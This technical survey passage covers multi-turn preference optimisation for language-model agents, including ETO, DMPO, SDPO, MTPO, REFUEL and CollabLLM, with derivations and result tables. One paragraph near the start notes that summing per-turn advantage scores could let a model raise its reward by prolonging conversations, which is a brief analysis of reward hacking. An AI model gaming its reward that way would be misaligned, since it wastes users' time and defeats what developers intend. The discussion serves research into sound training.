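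Judging decisions also takes more knowledge than judging outcomes. A rater has to know that 40% of login failures come from locked accounts to see that a successful guess was a poor choice. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes training procedures and interfaces intended to steer raters towards a chosen preference model. Neither helps when a program assigns the labels by checking whether the customer logged in, because that check measures only the outcome.

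The same distinction could explain why chat models trained one reply at a time work as well as they do. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider what happens when raters judge decisions but developers treat the learned scores as rewards. The scores then approximate advantages, so choosing the reply with the highest score is the right policy, provided the raters foresaw its effects. But if developers add up these scores over a conversation, and estimation errors make the best score at each turn slightly positive instead of zero, the model can raise its total by prolonging the chat.

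### What more comparisons can settle

Outcome labels might seem to need far more data than labels for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the difference is modest. They fit a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals, then use it to predict the expected return $J(\pi)$ of a new policy. With $n$ recorded sequences of $T$ steps, the error is at most of the order of

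$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any combination of state and action more common than in the records. Keeping the bound constant while doubling the number of steps takes eight times as much data, which is costly but far from exponential growth. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice between outcome and step supervision probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

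In dialogue, $C$ can be large because the state is the whole history, so the final state contains every earlier reply. In a board game, $C$ can stay small because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. If a policy doubles the probability of one particular reply at each of ten turns, the conversation containing those replies becomes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as common, and $C$ is at least that large. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement disappears when each state contains everything before it. Their bound for DPO also assumes deterministic responses, so it doesn't cover outcomes that depend partly on chance.

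Only some per-step scores are safe to use as rewards. Advantages are safe, whichever policy they are computed under, because their expected sum over a conversation equals the new policy's improvement over the old one. For example, always asking the login question raises the success rate by 0.24, which is the question's advantage. Q-values can fail because they can reward turns that change nothing. A pleasantry that had no effect would receive 0.66, the value of carrying on as before, in addition to the 0.6 for the instructions that follow, even though its advantage is zero.

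More comparisons remove the noise that comes from raters breaking ties at random and from good replies appearing in losing conversations. They can show how credit divides between turns only if the new conversations also combine replies in new ways. No amount of data corrects the errors that arise when raters break ties by style, or when whole-conversation DPO is trained on outcomes that depend on unpredictable users.

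In principle, developers can solve the luck problem with the same labels. They can fit an explicit reward model to the preferences between whole conversations and then apply reinforcement learning, which averages over the users' possible responses. Jia and colleagues prove a bound for the reward model that doesn't require predictable responses, but the bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores. They trace this growth to the Bradley–Terry model itself. The shortcut that deletes data shows why. A disaster that scores −20 would beat the careful reply about once in 485 million comparisons, and one that scores −8 about once in 3,000. The shortcut is worth taking on average if the disaster scores −8 but not if it scores −20, yet the two cases would almost certainly look the same in a few hundred comparisons.

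## Preference losses adapted to several turns

A label comparing two finished conversations doesn't show how much each turn contributed to the result. The two conversations may tie, the loser may contain good replies, and the winner may have done better only because of the user it happened to get. The methods below try to reduce these ambiguities by changing what they compare or how much each turn counts.

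### Complete sessions

Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) applies the whole-conversation DPO loss almost unchanged. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) built it in *Trial and Error* for language models that act in a simulated shopping site (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a household (ALFWorld). They first fine-tune a model on expert demonstrations. The model then attempts each training task once, and they pair its attempt with the expert's, treating the higher-scoring one as preferred. After training on these pairs, the new model makes fresh attempts and the cycle repeats.

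ETO discards pairs with equal scores, which removes the problem of ties but not the other three problems. One limitation Song and colleagues list is that ETO treats the model as wrong from its first action, although many runs go wrong only in the middle.

The table shows average rewards out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld columns cover task types that were not in the training data.

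| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert runs | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT on expert runs and the model's own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Adding the model's successes to the SFT data made little difference, so most of ETO's gain came from contrasting good runs with failures. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance improved for two rounds and then declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the next two left the model worse than it was after SFT. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, because every round reuses the same tasks and expert runs.

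ETO also needs good runs to use as preferred examples. Without expert demonstrations, pairing the untrained model's own attempts with each other lowered its WebShop reward from 17.9 to 12.5. SFT on the model's successful attempts raised the reward to 48.4, and ETO then added 2.8 points. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, which studies a grid world and a racing task, reports that DPO can also degrade a policy when it lacks valid negative examples.

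Song and colleagues tested whether comparing single actions would assign credit better. The model followed the expert's run up to some step, chose the next action itself and continued to the end. They then labelled that action good or bad according to the final reward. With ETO's usual settings, the WebShop reward fell to 8.3. Gentler training kept it at 62.8, slightly below SFT. They suspect that the final reward is too inaccurate a measure of a single action.

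*Agentic-DPO* (2026) compares single actions without scoring them. At each point in an expert's run, it trains the model to prefer the expert's action to the one the model would currently take. The paper reports gains for small models, including on long tasks with a user. The method depends on the expert choosing well. In the login example, four in five agents open with the reset instructions, so most of the labels would favour the worse opening. Truong and colleagues still compare complete runs because rewards for individual steps are hard to define.

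### Weights that fall from turn to turn

Once two conversations have diverged, DPO's normalising terms $Z(s)$ no longer cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, try to get around this with a method called DMPO, which changes what the divergence penalty measures. Instead of limiting how far the policy's replies move from the reference model's at each history, it limits changes in how often the policy visits each combination of history and reply. With turns numbered from 1, this visit frequency is

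$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later visits less weight, and the fraction in front makes the frequencies sum to 1. The best frequencies have the same form as the best policy in single-reply DPO:

$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Now $Z$ is the same for every history. It still does not cancel between conversations of different lengths, because each turn contributes a $\beta\log Z$ term and the longer conversation has more turns. DMPO therefore divides each conversation's discounted total by the sum of its discounts, which leaves one $\beta\log Z$ term on each side.

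The weights on individual replies follow from what a history contains. To reach the third history and give the third reply, the model must have given the first two replies as well. The log-ratio of the opening reply therefore appears in the term for every turn, while that of the last reply appears only once. The users' probabilities cancel as before. Adding up the terms gives each reply the weight

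$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma^{T}},$$

and the DMPO loss is the whole-conversation DPO loss with each log-ratio multiplied by its weight. For a conversation of three turns, the weights are as follows.

| Discount factor | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

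With $\gamma$ close to 0, DMPO trains only the opening reply. No value of $\gamma$ gives the equal weights that ETO uses.

DMPO thus divides credit among replies by a fixed rule, regardless of their content. This suits the login example, where the opening is the decision that matters, but it works less well for a long negotiation, because with ten turns and $\gamma = 0.9$ the closing reply has a weight of only 0.06. DMPO penalizes good replies late in a losing conversation less than ETO does, but it still penalizes a good opening in full. Like ETO, it handles ties only by discarding them.

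It also does not remove the effect of lucky users, because the ideal visit frequencies may again depend on users answering differently. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be unable to reach these frequencies, since each history is built from the previous one and the environment's response, but they call their loss a good approximation.

They tested DMPO on the same three tasks as ETO. When they removed repetitive and meaningless runs from the losing examples, DMPO scored 70.1 on WebShop against ETO's 69.8, and 61.7 against 61.1 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. The difference was larger on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 72.4 against 68.5. When they used the meaningless runs as losing examples, DMPO beat the unweighted loss by at most 2.5 points in eight of ten comparisons and lost one of the other two by 4.1.

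The best evidence for DMPO comes from varying the length of these noisy losing runs. As the runs got longer, performance fell quickly for models trained with ordinary DPO but changed little for models trained with DMPO. Smaller values of $\gamma$ also worked best with noisy data, as expected if the noise is mostly in the later steps.

Two other papers handle unequal lengths differently. *When and What to Teach* (2026), on agents that use websites, averages log-probabilities over turns, so every turn in a conversation has the same weight and longer conversations do not have larger totals. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) lines up two runs step by step and fills the gaps with placeholders. Its loss suppresses the placeholders and gives more weight to the steps where a user's privacy preferences made a difference.

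### Segments that start at an error

Ma and colleagues remove most of the conversation from the comparison. Their method, SDPO, starts with a role-played conversation in which the model did not achieve its character's goal, and builds a pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out a turn that mattered for the goal and that the model could have handled better.
2. The model resumes the conversation from just before that turn, five times. The best of the five becomes the preferred conversation if it scores higher than the original; otherwise the researchers discard the original.
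3. GPT-4o selects the part of the better conversation that made the difference, and the researchers take a segment of equal length from the original.

If the error is at turn $e$ and the segments have $k$ turns, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}\right]\right)\right].$$

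SDPO no longer penalises sensible replies before the error, because they are now part of the shared history. It also excludes pleasantries after the segment. Ties cannot occur because the new conversation must score higher. SDPO narrows credit to a few turns, but it gives every reply in the segment equal weight, so it does not determine how much each one contributed.

The shared history removes differences in how the partner behaved before the error, but the partner can still respond differently afterwards, so luck still affects which reply is preferred. Suppose the original reply works 60% of the time and failed by chance. Five new attempts with equally good replies will include at least one success 99% of the time, and training will then wrongly treat the original reply as worse. Choosing the best of five also favours risky replies. If one reply always scores 6 and another scores 9 or 1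 with equal probability, the second is worse on average but more likely to produce the highest-scoring conversation when the model tries it several times.

Ma and colleagues argue that DMPO's derivation applies the discount twice, once in the visit frequencies and again when it adds up the rewards. This criticism is doubtful, because the discount in the visit frequencies is the same for the policy and the reference model, so it cancels in their ratio and leaves only the discount on the rewards. Ma and colleagues also argue that the derivation introduces length normalisation without justifying it. This criticism is fair, because Shi and colleagues normalise to make $Z$ cancel, not because there is evidence that raters judge conversations by their average reward.

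SDPO's derivation doesn't justify the equal weights in its loss. It starts from the same visit frequencies, without the second discount, and cancels $Z$ by using segments of equal length. But the opening reply of a segment should still appear in the term for every later turn, so the weights for three turns should be 3, 2 and 1.

The derivation by Xiong and colleagues, which penalises divergence at each reply, does lead to equal weights. It requires the other speaker's responses to be predictable, but the conversations can differ in length. They also note that their method can learn from preferences between partial conversations that share a history, the kind of pair SDPO uses.

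### SDPO in role-played conversations

Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to imitate GPT-4-turbo's conversations, then trained it further with one of the preference methods. They tested it on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of social situations such as negotiations, in which each character has a private goal. The model talked to a copy of itself, to GPT-4o and to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o rated how well the model achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the conversation affected the characters' relationship, from −5 to 5. The first column of scores averages both ratings across the three partners.

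| Training | Average of six ratings | Goal, talking to itself | Goal, talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.16 | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO on a single reply | 5.34 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| ETO | 5.45 | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | 5.43 | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | 5.63 | 8.56 | 8.13 |

All three methods that compare several turns did better than single-reply DPO, and SDPO did best. Further SFT on SDPO's preferred conversations averaged only 5.17, so the contrast with the worse conversations was essential here too. With a Mistral model, SDPO again came first and single-reply DPO last among the preference methods.

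The differences are small, and each figure comes from a single test run, although Ma and colleagues say that scores were stable between runs. SDPO beat ETO on goal achievement by 0.27 points when the model talked to itself but by only 0.11 when it talked to GPT-4o. Almost every stage also relied on GPT-4o, which located the errors, chose the segments, played some of the partners in training and rated the results. Three of the researchers checked 40 of its error locations and 40 of its segment choices. On average they judged 27 of the error locations correct, 11 ambiguous and 2 wrong, with similar figures for the segments.

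A further experiment helps to separate the effects of resampling and trimming. When the researchers resampled from the error but trained on all the remaining turns, the model scored 8.19 for its goal in conversations with itself. This is slightly below the score for ETO, which samples whole new conversations, and well below the 8.56 that SDPO reached with trimmed segments. Trimming therefore seems to account for most of the gain. However, sampling whole new conversations produced better winning conversations, which may hide a benefit of resampling from the error.

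Training on segments of unequal length gave worse results. When the losing segment was longer than the winning one, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. When the winning segment was longer, training didn't collapse, but the model improved less. Ma and colleagues take this as support for their derivation. A simpler possible explanation is that, with a longer losing segment, the loss lowers the probability of more replies than it raises.

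### Whole-dialogue and single-turn pairs in dialogue games

Horst and colleagues compared two kinds of pair in the same set of dialogue games, starting from the models they had trained with SFT. A whole-dialogue pair contains a won game and a lost or aborted one that began from the same position. A single-turn pair contains a reply from a won game and another reply to the same history.

| Model | Training | Trained games | Unseen games |
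|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | SFT, then whole-dialogue DPO | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | SFT, then single-turn DPO | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| 70 billion parameters | SFT | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| 70 billion parameters | SFT, then whole-dialogue DPO | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | SFT, then single-turn DPO | 38.7 | 50.7 |

DPO made both models worse, whether it used single-turn or whole-dialogue pairs. Single-turn pairs did slightly less damage, but there were about 88,000 of them and only 10,000 whole-dialogue pairs, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind is better. The DPO data also omitted one of the seven trained games, which may have lowered both scores on those games.

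After whole-dialogue DPO, the larger model completed only 52% of the trained games within the rules, down from 82%. In the games it completed, the quality of its play rose from 66 to 70. Training on whole dialogues may have taught it something about strategy while damaging its ability to follow the rules. Horst and colleagues suspect that DPO made the preferred replies less likely along with the rejected ones.

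Single-turn pairs remove differences in the earlier history, but here they rest on the assumption that every reply in a won game was good. Horst and colleagues acknowledge that this can be false, for example when a player makes a mistake and then corrects it. A lucky guess in the login example would also count as a good reply under this assumption.

The source of the games may matter as much as the kind of pair. Horst and colleagues took theirs from transcripts of many different models, whereas Ma and colleagues mostly used their own model's conversations. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo produce the winning conversations instead, those conversations scored higher than the model's own. But the model trained on them had a lower goal score (8.11) than the model trained on its own conversations with the same partner (8.42).

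### Preferences between policies

Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), by Shani and colleagues, learns from preferences between finished conversations but does not give every reply in the preferred one the same credit. It first trains a preference model to predict how likely a rater is to prefer one finished conversation to another. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this model doesn't assume that each conversation has a hidden score, so it can represent circular preferences, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

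Without scores, a policy can be good only in comparison with another policy. MTPO defines the Q-value of a reply against an opponent $\pi'$:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[P(\tau\succ\pi') - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_i)\big)\;\Big|\;s_t,a_t\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the finished conversation, and $P(\tau\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers it to a conversation by the opponent $\pi'$. The opponent starts from the user's first message, not from $s_t$. A reply must therefore do well against conversations that took a different path from the start.

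In the login example, suppose the opponent is the recorded agents, who succeed 66% of the time, and that when two conversations have the same outcome, raters choose between them with equal probability. Raters then prefer a successful conversation with probability $0.34 + 0.33 = 0.67$ and a failed one with probability 0.17. Without the divergence penalty, the Q-value is $0.9 \times 0.67 + 0.1 \times 0.17 = 0.62$ for the question and 0.47 for the instructions. The question has the higher value even though some conversations that begin with it fail.

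During training, the current policy is its own opponent, an arrangement known as self-play. In round $k$, with step size $\eta_k$, the update is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\beta\eta_k}\;\pi_k(a\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_k}\;e^{\eta_k Q^{\pi_k,\pi_k}(s,a)}.$$

The first two factors keep the new policy close to the reference model and to the current policy. The third makes a reply more likely if it tends to lead to conversations that beat the current policy's. Shani and colleagues prove that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time once the divergence penalties are included. If $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium and $\bar Q$ is the largest possible size of a Q-value, then

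$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k)\;\le\;\frac{32\,T\,\bar Q^2}{\beta^2(k+1)},$$

where the divergence is between distributions over whole conversations. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The proof assumes exact Q-values at every history, and the researchers' limit on $\bar Q$ grows as the reference model's least likely reply becomes rarer. For a language model the bound is far too loose to predict how long training takes. In practice, Shani and colleagues estimate the values with a critic and leave out the term that keeps the new policy close to the current one.

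MTPO deals with three of the four ambiguities by averaging over conversations. The Q-values divide credit among the turns, a good reply keeps its high value even if one conversation containing it fails, and the effects of easy and difficult users balance out. Ties are still a problem if raters break them based on style.

A policy can win most comparisons and still have a worse average outcome than the alternative. In the earlier choice between a careful reply and a shortcut that sometimes deletes a user's data, the shortcut wins 66% of comparisons, so MTPO favours it. If the reference model chooses each equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium policy takes the shortcut 83% of the time, even though the shortcut's average score is −1.1.

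### Teaching a student and selling a car

Shani and colleagues created Education Dialogue to test MTPO on a task without a natural score. A teacher model has to explain a topic to a student model without being told which way of learning, such as discussion, suits the student best. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and supplied the preferences between finished conversations.

Two single-turn baselines were trained on pairs of replies to the same history. In one, the judge saw only the replies and estimated their effect on the rest of the conversation. In the other, the researchers continued both conversations to the end and the judge compared the results. A third baseline, multi-turn RLHF, used preferences between finished conversations but converted them into Bradley–Terry scores.

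The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the method in each row to the method in each column, across 1,000 conversations with a 770-million-parameter model. The single-turn method here is the one whose judge saw only the replies. The MTPO variant mixes the current policy with the reference model during self-play, which makes the two conversations in a pair less alike.

| Method | Against SFT | Against single-turn RLHF | Against multi-turn RLHF |
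|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF | 79.4% | – | 45.2% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 83.6% | 54.8% | – |
| MTPO with mixing | 91.4% | 72.3% | 71.2% |

Labelling finished conversations instead of single replies gave RLHF only a small advantage, at 54.8%. MTPO's lead was much larger, so most of it must come from how the method uses the preferences. But comparing policies directly was not enough by itself. In a larger set of comparisons judged by a smaller model, a single-turn method that did this lost to single-turn RLHF. Shani and colleagues suggest that it optimised too hard for an inaccurate model of single-turn preferences.

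In the same comparisons, the baseline that continued each conversation to its end did no better than the baseline that didn't. The judge preferred it 48.5% of the time. MTPO with mixing beat the baseline with continuations 63.4% of the time. In the clarifying-question experiments, by contrast, labels based on later turns clearly helped. Shani and colleagues point out that such labels reflect how a reply works out under the policy that continued the conversation, so they become outdated as training changes that policy. REFUEL avoids this by collecting new continuations from the current model.

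No people took part in these tests, and the judge's instructions rewarded clarity, enthusiasm and encouragement as well as understanding. The results therefore show that MTPO produces teaching that a language model rates highly, which may not be the same as teaching that helps students learn.

In Car Dealer, a model plays a seller who tries to get the highest price from a simulated customer, so the price provides an objective score. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 with exact preferences calculated from the prices and 58.6 with a learned preference model, while multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. MTPO therefore learned about as well from comparisons as reinforcement learning did from prices. MTPO scored higher with the learned model than with exact preferences, which suggests that differences of a point or so depend on details of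 the set-up. The experiment had no single-turn baseline, so it does not test the researchers' example of the high opening price.

### Separating strategy from wording

Preferences between conversations depend on wording and on decisions such as whether to ask a question. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization*, use separate models for the decisions and the wording. At each turn, an "expert" model chooses up to five skills from a fixed list, and a "customer service" model writes a reply that must use them.

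The method (GOPO) trains both models by reinforcement learning and, despite its name, has no loss over pairs of conversations. The expert's reward measures how closely the skills it chooses match a list that a teacher model prepared in advance. It gives more credit for the teacher's top choices and for putting them first. Suppose the teacher's list for the login complaint is to ask a question and then reassure the customer. An expert that chooses both in that order scores 1, one that reverses them scores 0.80, and one that only sends instructions scores 0. GPT-4 scores the wording of the replies.

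GOPO avoids all four ambiguities because it doesn't learn from comparisons of outcomes. It relies on the teacher to work out which decisions lead to success. Xu and colleagues describe the reward as tied to business results, but neither part of it measures whether the customer bought something or got their problem solved. If the teacher never suggests asking a question, nothing in GOPO's training encourages it to ask one.

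Xu and colleagues designed the main measure themselves. It gives credit for matching the customer's needs, providing information and guiding the customer towards a next step, and more credit for doing so in fewer turns. The table shows scores out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. MultiWOZ is a public collection of conversations about tasks such as bookings, and the other three datasets are internal.

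| Dataset | SFT | PPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mgshop | 83.6 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| TmallBrand-A | 76.9 | 80.4 | 83.9 |
| TmallBrand-B | 75.9 | 81.3 | 84.2 |
| MultiWOZ | 70.2 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

GOPO beat PPO by between 3 and 7 points on the internal data but by less than half a point on the public data. Without a DPO baseline, the results do not show how GOPO compares with the preference losses.

Xu and colleagues also tested a 14-billion-parameter model with and without the separate strategy expert. Before training, adding the expert raised the score on Mgshop from 43.3 to 73.5. After training, it raised the score only from 93.7 to 94.8 on Mgshop and from 80.2 to 85.1 on TmallBrand-A.

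## Scoring a reply by the conversations that follow it

The Q-value of a reply is the average final score of the conversations that could follow it, so the most direct way to estimate it is to generate some of those conversations. Developers have the model write two different replies to the same conversation history, continue both conversations to the end and compare the final scores. Because the history is the same, it can't account for a difference between the scores.

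Methods of this kind rely on language models to simulate users, because comparing replies means restarting the conversation from the same point. A model can restart when given the earlier text again, whereas a person would remember the replies they had already read. The quality of the results is therefore limited by how closely the simulated users match real ones.

### One pair is unbiased but noisy

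Let $a$ and $a'$ be two replies to the history $s$, and let $R(\tau)$ and $R(\tau')$ be the final scores of the conversations that follow them. If the current policy $\pi$ continues both conversations, the average score after each reply is its Q-value by definition. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau) - R(\tau') \mid s, a, a'\big] = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a').$$

In 36% of the login pairs, only the conversation that follows the question succeeds, and in 6%, only the one that follows the instructions does. The difference in scores therefore averages 0.3, which is the gap between the two Q-values. Any single pair gives a difference of 1, 0 or −1, so it takes about 15 pairs for the 95% margin of error to fall below the gap. If the two success rates were 60% and 62%, it would take about 4,600 pairs.

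The estimate is unbiased only if developers use every pair as it comes, instead of keeping the best of several attempts as SDPO does.

### REFUEL's algorithm and loss

Gao and colleagues build REFUEL on this comparison. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user, starting from a prompt in a dataset, for a randomly chosen number of turns.
2. The researchers pick one of those turns at random and return to the history at that point. The model writes a second reply and continues the conversation to the same length.
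3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. The model trains on all the pairs, and the next round begins with the updated model.

The aim in round $k$ is to raise the expected Q-value without moving far from the current policy $\pi_k$. The best solution has the same form as in DPO:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)}.$$

The step size $\eta$ plays the role of $1/\beta$. The normalising term cancels between the two replies as it does in DPO, so the difference between their log-ratios should equal $\eta$ times the difference between the Q-values. REFUEL replaces the unknown Q-values with the two final scores and minimises the squared error:

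$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)}{\pi_k(a'\mid s)}\right] - \big[R(\tau) - R(\tau')\big]\right)^2\right].$$

Squared error suits noisy targets because the prediction that minimises it is their average. For the login question, the targets are 1, 0 and −1, and the best fit is 0.3. With $\eta = 10$, an exact update multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{3}$, or about 20. The model then asks 83% of the time instead of 20%, and 85% of customers log in instead of 66%. A second exact update would raise the rate of asking to 99%, because it starts from the new policy rather than a fixed reference model.

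The loss deals with all four ambiguities of whole-conversation preferences. A tie gives a target of zero, so it doesn't have to be broken at random. Only the two replies at the chosen turn enter the loss, so it doesn't penalize good replies elsewhere in a losing conversation. Averaging over rollouts reduces the effect of luck and counts rare disasters in proportion to how often they happen. The shortcut that sometimes deletes a user's data has an average target of −1.1 against the careful reply, so REFUEL makes the shortcut less likely. This requires enough rollouts to include some of the disasters, and a reward model that gives them low enough scores.

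### What the guarantee assumes

Gao and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds at least one of the policies is nearly as good as any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that the training data cover. The gap in expected score is at most of the order of

$$T\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}} + T\sqrt{C_s\,C_a\,\epsilon}.$$

The first term halves when the number of rounds quadruples. In the second term, $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the regression on the model's own conversations. The coefficient $C_s$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ makes any history more common than the training policies do, and $C_a$ is the same factor for replies.

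Covering the histories is the hard part, because $C_s$ can grow exponentially with the number of turns, like the coefficient in Jia and colleagues' bound. The guarantee is weak for strategies the model would almost never try by itself. The proof also starts from a policy that chooses replies uniformly at random, not from a working chat model as real training does.

Using pairs relaxes one condition. A method that predicts Q-values directly has to learn both how well a conversation is going and which reply is better. In REFUEL, the model has to represent only differences between replies, because anything that depends only on the history cancels. Gao and colleagues construct a case where the policy can represent these differences perfectly, but the best direct prediction of the Q-values has a mean squared error of 1.

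### Win rates by turn

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts. The baselines were DPO and REBEL, an earlier single-turn method with the same squared loss as REFUEL. Some versions of these baselines trained only the last reply. Others, marked "any turn, old histories", continued conversations to the end from a random turn but took the history before that turn from the dataset, much like the single-turn baseline with continuations in the MTPO study.

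| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last reply, old histories and replies | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| DPO, last reply, new histories | 56.8% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| DPO, any turn, old histories | 57.4% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| REBEL, last reply, new histories | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REBEL, any turn, old histories | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
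| REFUEL, two rounds | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, no further training | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

REFUEL was slightly behind the best baselines in the first two turns and ahead from the third, as expected of a method that gives up some immediate appeal for later benefit. The REBEL rows help explain this because REBEL uses the same loss and differs only in its data. Both REBEL versions averaged 54.2% over the five turns and REFUEL averaged 56.6%, so fresh histories and training on every turn each seem to help. But with 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points either way, and many of the gaps are smaller. The test also used the same simulator as training.

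In a second experiment, the user's messages came from existing datasets in a fixed order, regardless of the model's replies. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on one dataset and 79.6% on the other. REBEL trained on the last reply with new histories won 80.2% and 73.4%. A scripted user cannot answer a clarifying question, so REFUEL's gains must come from the model handling its own earlier replies better. On the second dataset, REBEL trained on any turn with old histories won only 34.4%. This is hard to reconcile with its good results in the first experiment and suggests that training on old histories can make the model much worse in some set-ups.

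### CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward

REFUEL leaves the scoring to a general reward model. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, instead design a score for working with someone who has a goal $g$ that they have not fully stated. The multiturn-aware reward of a reply is the expected score of the conversations that follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(a\mid s,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\tau\mid g)\mid s,a\big].$$

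This is a Q-value under another name. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It knows the goal, and its prompt tells it to keep to the style of the user's earlier messages and to behave like a typical user. To save computation, each simulation runs for at most $w$ further turns. The score of a conversation has three parts:

$$R^*(\tau\mid g) = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1) + \text{interactivity}.$$

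The task score compares the final result with a reference solution. The second term is a penalty, capped at 1, that grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

The window $w$ is the number of exchanges simulated after a reply to score it. With $w = 0$, the login question gets no task score because the model hasn't given any instructions yet. With $w = 1$, the simulated customer answers, the model sends the matching instructions, and the question gets credit for them. A seller's high opening price might need a much longer window before its benefit showed up in the score.

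Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on three tasks. In the first, the model helps a simulated user write an article, and the BLEU score measures how much of its wording matches a published article that the user has in mind. The second is programming, scored by whether the code passes tests, and the third is difficult school mathematics. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and four versions that used the new reward.

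| Model | Article match (BLEU) | Code passes | Mathematics correct | Interactivity on articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| SFT on the best-scoring replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| DPO on pairs made in advance | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
| DPO with new pairs during training | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

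The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model amounts to two to four points on each task. Interactivity rose much more, but it was part of the reward.

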